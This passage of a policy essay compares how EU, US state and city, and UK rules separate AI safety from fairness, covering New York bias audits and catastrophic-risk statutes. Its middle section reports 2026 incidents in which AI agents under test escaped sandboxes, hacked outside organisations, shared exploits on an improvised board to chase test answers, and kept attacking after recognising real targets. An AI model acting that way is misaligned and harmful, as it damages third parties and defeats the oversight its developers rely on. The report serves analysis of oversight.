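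Much of this evidence, including the framework, is still documentary, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A company can also go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But a regulator who reads a framework can later check whether the company did what it promised, which is impossible if the company decides what is acceptable only after seeing the results.

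### Who signed, and what they get for it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Article 55 applies to companies with models on the EU market, whether or not they sign.

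Signing the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues write that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and only a harmonised standard could provide the presumption. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models.

This should make checklist compliance less attractive, because the AI Office may still tell a company that follows every measure in the Code that it missed a risk. But Bertuzzi reports that companies that signed the Code expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company may still have some reason to do what the Code lists and little more.

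### Safety and security share a chapter, and fairness is elsewhere

The chapter still groups safety with security. Safety measures are meant to stop the model from doing harm, for instance by training it to refuse requests for help making weapons. Security measures are meant to stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it. An auditor can check door locks, access logs and staff vetting more easily than whether a model would resist human control, so effort could in principle shift from safety to security.

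I expect less drift between security and safety than between fairness and safety, though, because security and safety work support each other. A thief who copies a model can retrain it to drop its refusals, so keeping a model safe requires good security. The chapter's security measures also treat the model as a possible insider threat and call for sandboxes, which are isolated computers that limit what a model can reach. Security isn't obviously the easier option either, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that signatories may need extra time for the cybersecurity measures in particular.

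The duties for the most capable models mostly leave out fairness. The Code includes non-discrimination among its examples of other risks that a company should consider, and lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that could contribute to a systemic risk. A company could therefore consider bias, conclude that it isn't systemic and do no further work on it. The Act deals with fairness mainly where someone uses a model for a listed purpose such as hiring. That is sensible, since whether a gap between groups is unjustified depends on the decision being made. But a general chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men may fall under neither the compulsory tests for the most capable models nor those for listed purposes.

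The AI Act separated catastrophic risks from bias and put the catastrophic risks first. This arrangement had its first serious test in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was measuring how well its models could attack software, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its released products have to see their full ability. Sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

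The agents escaped, shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised, and searched other organisations' systems for answers to the test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also entered a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

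OpenAI had warnings, as BP did at Texas City. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared server. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later.

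OpenAI's explanation resembles effort displacement. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the rules of their environment, and the test score did not depend on staying inside the sandbox. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the later attacks did not raise their scores.

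### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

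Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only about a 12% chance of reading any of the six.

Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were connected to the internet, so Claude had not broken out of a sealed environment. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.

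That description is fair for how the incidents began but leaves out part of how they continued. In all four runs that involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised that the target was real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the suspicion. A newer research model did stop once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

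Neither company's models caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot". But both incidents involved cyberattacks on targets that no human had told the models to attack, so they relate to two of the four risks the Code names, cyber offence and loss of control.

The incidents also show that a test environment can be much less isolated than its documentation indicates. An auditor at either company could have confirmed that a policy required isolated test environments, and at Anthropic could even have read an instruction stating that there was no internet access. Only someone who tried the connections would have discovered that the environments could reach the internet. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the steps that could have prevented the incidents.

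### The AI Office starts asking questions

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. From 2 August 2026 it could demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All the break-ins happened before that date, so the companies may argue that the Commission can't fine them for their earlier conduct.

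Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October the office sent the companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them but said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

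On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

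### Does the Act reach into the laboratory?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what they were doing. Article 2(8), in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, OpenAI's unreleased research model was never covered, and OpenAI may not have had to report what the model did.

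Other passages suggest that the duties can apply before release. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the duties began only at release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that builds a model into its own product has put the model on the market, with an exception for some purely internal uses. That exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. But this passage concerns models that a company is using, and a model that is only being tested is arguably not yet in use.

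Apollo Research takes a middle position, arguing that the Act applies once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it, but doesn't cover earlier experiments and training. The Commission would then need to know whether OpenAI's staff were using the research model for anything besides tests. It would also need to know which other models were already on sale at the time of the break-ins, since the exemption is harder to claim for those.

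The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents' escape into the real world is probably a weaker argument for applying this exclusion than it sounds, because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside a laboratory, and both companies meant to keep their tests inside one.

Lawmakers included the exemption to respect scientific freedom and avoid burdening research that might never lead to a product. This works for most products, such as a toy, which can't hurt a child before it leaves the factory, but an agent with an internet connection can do harm during its first test.

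The Code goes further than the narrow reading of the Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Code is voluntary, so if the Act doesn't apply to internal tests, breaking a commitment about them may have no legal consequence.

### Scope, enforcement or method

These incidents are poor evidence that grouping requirements together causes neglect. The EU had already given the most capable models their own duties, which explicitly cover cyberattacks and loss of control but largely leave out bias. Both companies' failures happened during the kind of testing that critics of the high-risk requirements want more of, and neither company has blamed fairness work or a shared compliance budget.

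People disagree about what went wrong with the separate rules. If the narrow reading of the exemption is right, the rules did not cover internal tests, and only an amendment would change that. If the Act does cover them, the problem may have been enforcement, since the AI Office had no powers when the agents got out. The experts who led the drafting had warned in 2025 that the office had too few staff, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

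Method seems to me the most convincing explanation, because it holds under either reading of the law. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, and Anthropic and Irregular did not check a connection they believed was closed. Even an inspector with full powers might have missed both problems if they had only read the companies' frameworks. Finding them would have taken someone who tried to escape the sandbox before the agents did and had the authority to stop the tests.

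## Laws and institutes that keep bias and catastrophic risk apart

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models mostly leave fairness to other parts of the Act. American lawmakers have gone further and put bias and catastrophic risk in different statutes. New York City has a law about bias in hiring software, while California, New York State and Illinois have laws about catastrophic risk from the largest models. The British government announced in 2025 that its AI testing institute would not focus on bias. If grouping these subjects leads companies and authorities to neglect whatever is hard to measure, separating them should reduce that neglect.

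### New York City's impact ratio

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit and a notice to applicants (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

The main result is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

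impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other discrimination laws would apply.

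The ratio doesn't show whether a gap is due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a ten-point gap could easily be luck.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, and the ratio between them is 0.25.

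The audit also omits age, disability and pregnancy. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. The law doesn't require anyone to test whether the tool picks good employees or whether applicants can trick it.

### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024. Of the reports containing these audits, 75% used records of real applicants and 16% used test data, which the law allows when real data is too scarce. Some of the test data came from a random-number function. In a large sample, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

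Real data had problems too. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, so an employer can post an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 advanced, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

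Using this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants are assumed to be divided among groups in the same way as the others.

The law compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did, mostly because their auditors interpreted differently which groups could serve as the comparison. Selection rates are easier to audit than hazard analyses, but two auditors can still get different results if the rules leave them enough choices. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to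 collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers that posted nothing

Most employers seem to have published no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because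 an outsider can't tell whether an employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

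Wright and colleagues found mostly favourable results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In the larger and later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which may contain dozens of ratios, so the two conflict less than they appear to. The later figure also shows that some employers published unflattering audits.

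In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

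The department had relied on complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. It has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that carries out these audits.

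New York City's law covered one measurable property and still led largely to checklist compliance, so grouping requirements can't be the reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom's job-design result suggests that separating an easily measured task lets a regulator reward it strongly, but the city set no pass mark and rarely checked compliance. Since publishing a bad result could hurt an employer more than hiding it, their model gives no reason to expect employers to put much effort into these audits.

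The law still led employers to publish figures they would otherwise have kept private, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

### Three state laws on catastrophe

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address catastrophic risk. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

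All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
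- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft of the California law set the limit at 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The laws use these numbers to define which disasters count, but they don't specify how unlikely a disaster must be before a developer may release a model. Testers therefore have no value of p to use in the rule of three, as is also the case under the AI Act.

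Here is how the duties compare, in the texts published by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety framework and audits in January 2028 |
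| Published safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | Same wording as California |
| Published before release | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, in a machine-readable format |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

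The ten topics include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its protections against model theft and its use of outside evaluators. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the laws don't specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the use of outside evaluators among the things an Illinois framework must do. The statute's wording is weaker, and a developer could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

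Developers must follow the framework they publish. In New York and Illinois, breaking it can bring a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers can be fined for skipping a demanding test only if they promised to run it, which gives them a reason to write modest frameworks, though customers and the press may notice. The first fine is also small, at no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

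These laws cover a developer's internal use of its models more clearly than the EU's do. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report four kinds of incident, three of which require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out break-ins in 2026, but it may not have required a report. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the break-ins, so at most the fourth kind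 would apply. Lawyers could argue over whether escaping a sandbox counts as deceiving the developer, and whether a test of hacking ability was designed to bring out that deception.

### Whether anyone checks the testing

California's SB 53 does not require anyone outside an AI company to check the quality of its tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York set up an oversight office within its financial regulator, but lawmakers dropped independent audits from the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

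Illinois is the exception, because from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks and published reports. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and access to all materials it reasonably needs. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business, as with the EU's notified bodies.

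The Illinois audit mainly covers compliance and internal controls. The statute doesn't require the auditor to rerun a test, attack the model or try to escape a sandbox. If a framework requires weekly tests for dangerous capabilities, the auditor can confirm that staff ran them, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything. BP's audits at Texas City had a similar weakness, because they focused on whether required systems existed.

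Cooley expects more from these audits, including evidence that safeguards work. A good auditor could interpret the duty that way. If a framework promised isolated test environments, checking compliance might well include testing whether those environments are isolated. But the statute refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors have had little time to develop any for this purpose. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives them about a year and a half to build the expertise.

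The audits could also discourage candour. Cooley warns developers that a report may give regulators a "roadmap" to their weaknesses and become evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. New York City's employers had a similar reason to withhold their audits. Illinois developers will find it harder to withhold theirs, because the state will know who they are and can fine them for having no audit. They may still redact trade secrets and security details, and they only have to send the state the redacted copy.

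### The UK institute's change of remit

On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study the criminal misuse of AI.

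In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the change was mostly in name, and dropping bias freed little time for other work. But Kyle's promise was misleading if the institute had done substantial work on bias.

"Security" in the institute's new name means national security, which is broader than resistance to attack. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute therefore kept loss of control within its remit. Much of the work on RepliBench, its self-replication tests, probably began before the renaming, because the institute published them only two months after it.

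Critics worried about what would happen to fairness. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was "deeply concerned". In his letter, Kyle answered that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance.

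Kyle's answer is only partly reassuring. The letter supports developers of new methods but doesn't name anyone who would test the latest models for bias. British equality law still prohibits discrimination by employers and public bodies that use AI, but it works mainly after someone has been harmed and suspects the reason, which is the difficulty New York's applicants faced.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused on the UK institute's partnership with a defence ministry laboratory. It described the partnership as a turn towards AI in defence and warned that such systems have their own security weaknesses. An institute that stops working on bias may therefore take on defence work instead of doing more to prevent accidents.

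### Gains, losses and gaps

Separation gave catastrophic risk a clear place in law. The three states' statutes name loss of control, and a developer can't meet any of their duties by showing good results on bias. In the UK, separation meant that a group of specialists didn't have to divide their time between bias and weapons, though they may never have done so. New York City gained little from separation because its law was weak even on bias, the only property it covered.

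Separate laws can also leave gaps that a grouped law would cover. The triage program that misreads lactate levels kills patients one at a time. It isn't a hiring tool, and it is unlikely to be one of the huge models the state laws cover. Even if it were, no single incident would kill more than 50 people. Neither kind of law would apply to it, but the AI Act's risk-management duty would. The same is true of a grid controller built on a small model, even if it could black out a region. Other laws on medical devices and electricity may fill some of these gaps, but only if lawmakers notice them.

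A useless product can also look good under a law that covers only one property. A hiring tool that scored applicants at random would do very well in a New York City bias audit if the groups were large. The AI Act would also require the tool's provider to show that it was accurate.

A supporter of separation could reply that lawmakers can fix gaps by passing more laws, whereas grouping may weaken the evidence about every system it covers. These cases can't show whether grouping has that effect. The EU's high-risk requirements do not yet apply, so there is no grouped law in operation to compare with the separate ones. Leading developers had also published safety frameworks before any of the state laws existed, as California's legislature acknowledged, so their tests for dangerous capabilities are poor evidence of what separate laws achieve.

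The cases also differ in ways that could matter more than how they group requirements. Local Law 144 has applied to employers of all kinds since 2023, and the city department enforcing it waited for complaints. California's law is less than a year old and covers a few very large companies, and the other two don't take effect until 2027. The UK institute is a research body, not a regulator, so its change of remit placed no duties on companies. If frontier developers comply better than New York's employers did, it may simply be because a state can monitor a few well-known companies more easily than a city can monitor thousands of employers.

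Illinois may eventually provide a better test, because its law adds an audit to duties that are otherwise much like California's. But the same companies operate in both states, and an audit in Illinois could change how they test everywhere, so researchers would have to compare each company's testing before and after 2028, or look at developers whose revenue is just under $500 million. They would learn whether audits improve testing for catastrophic risk, but not whether grouping it with fairness requirements weakens it, because neither state's law includes fairness.
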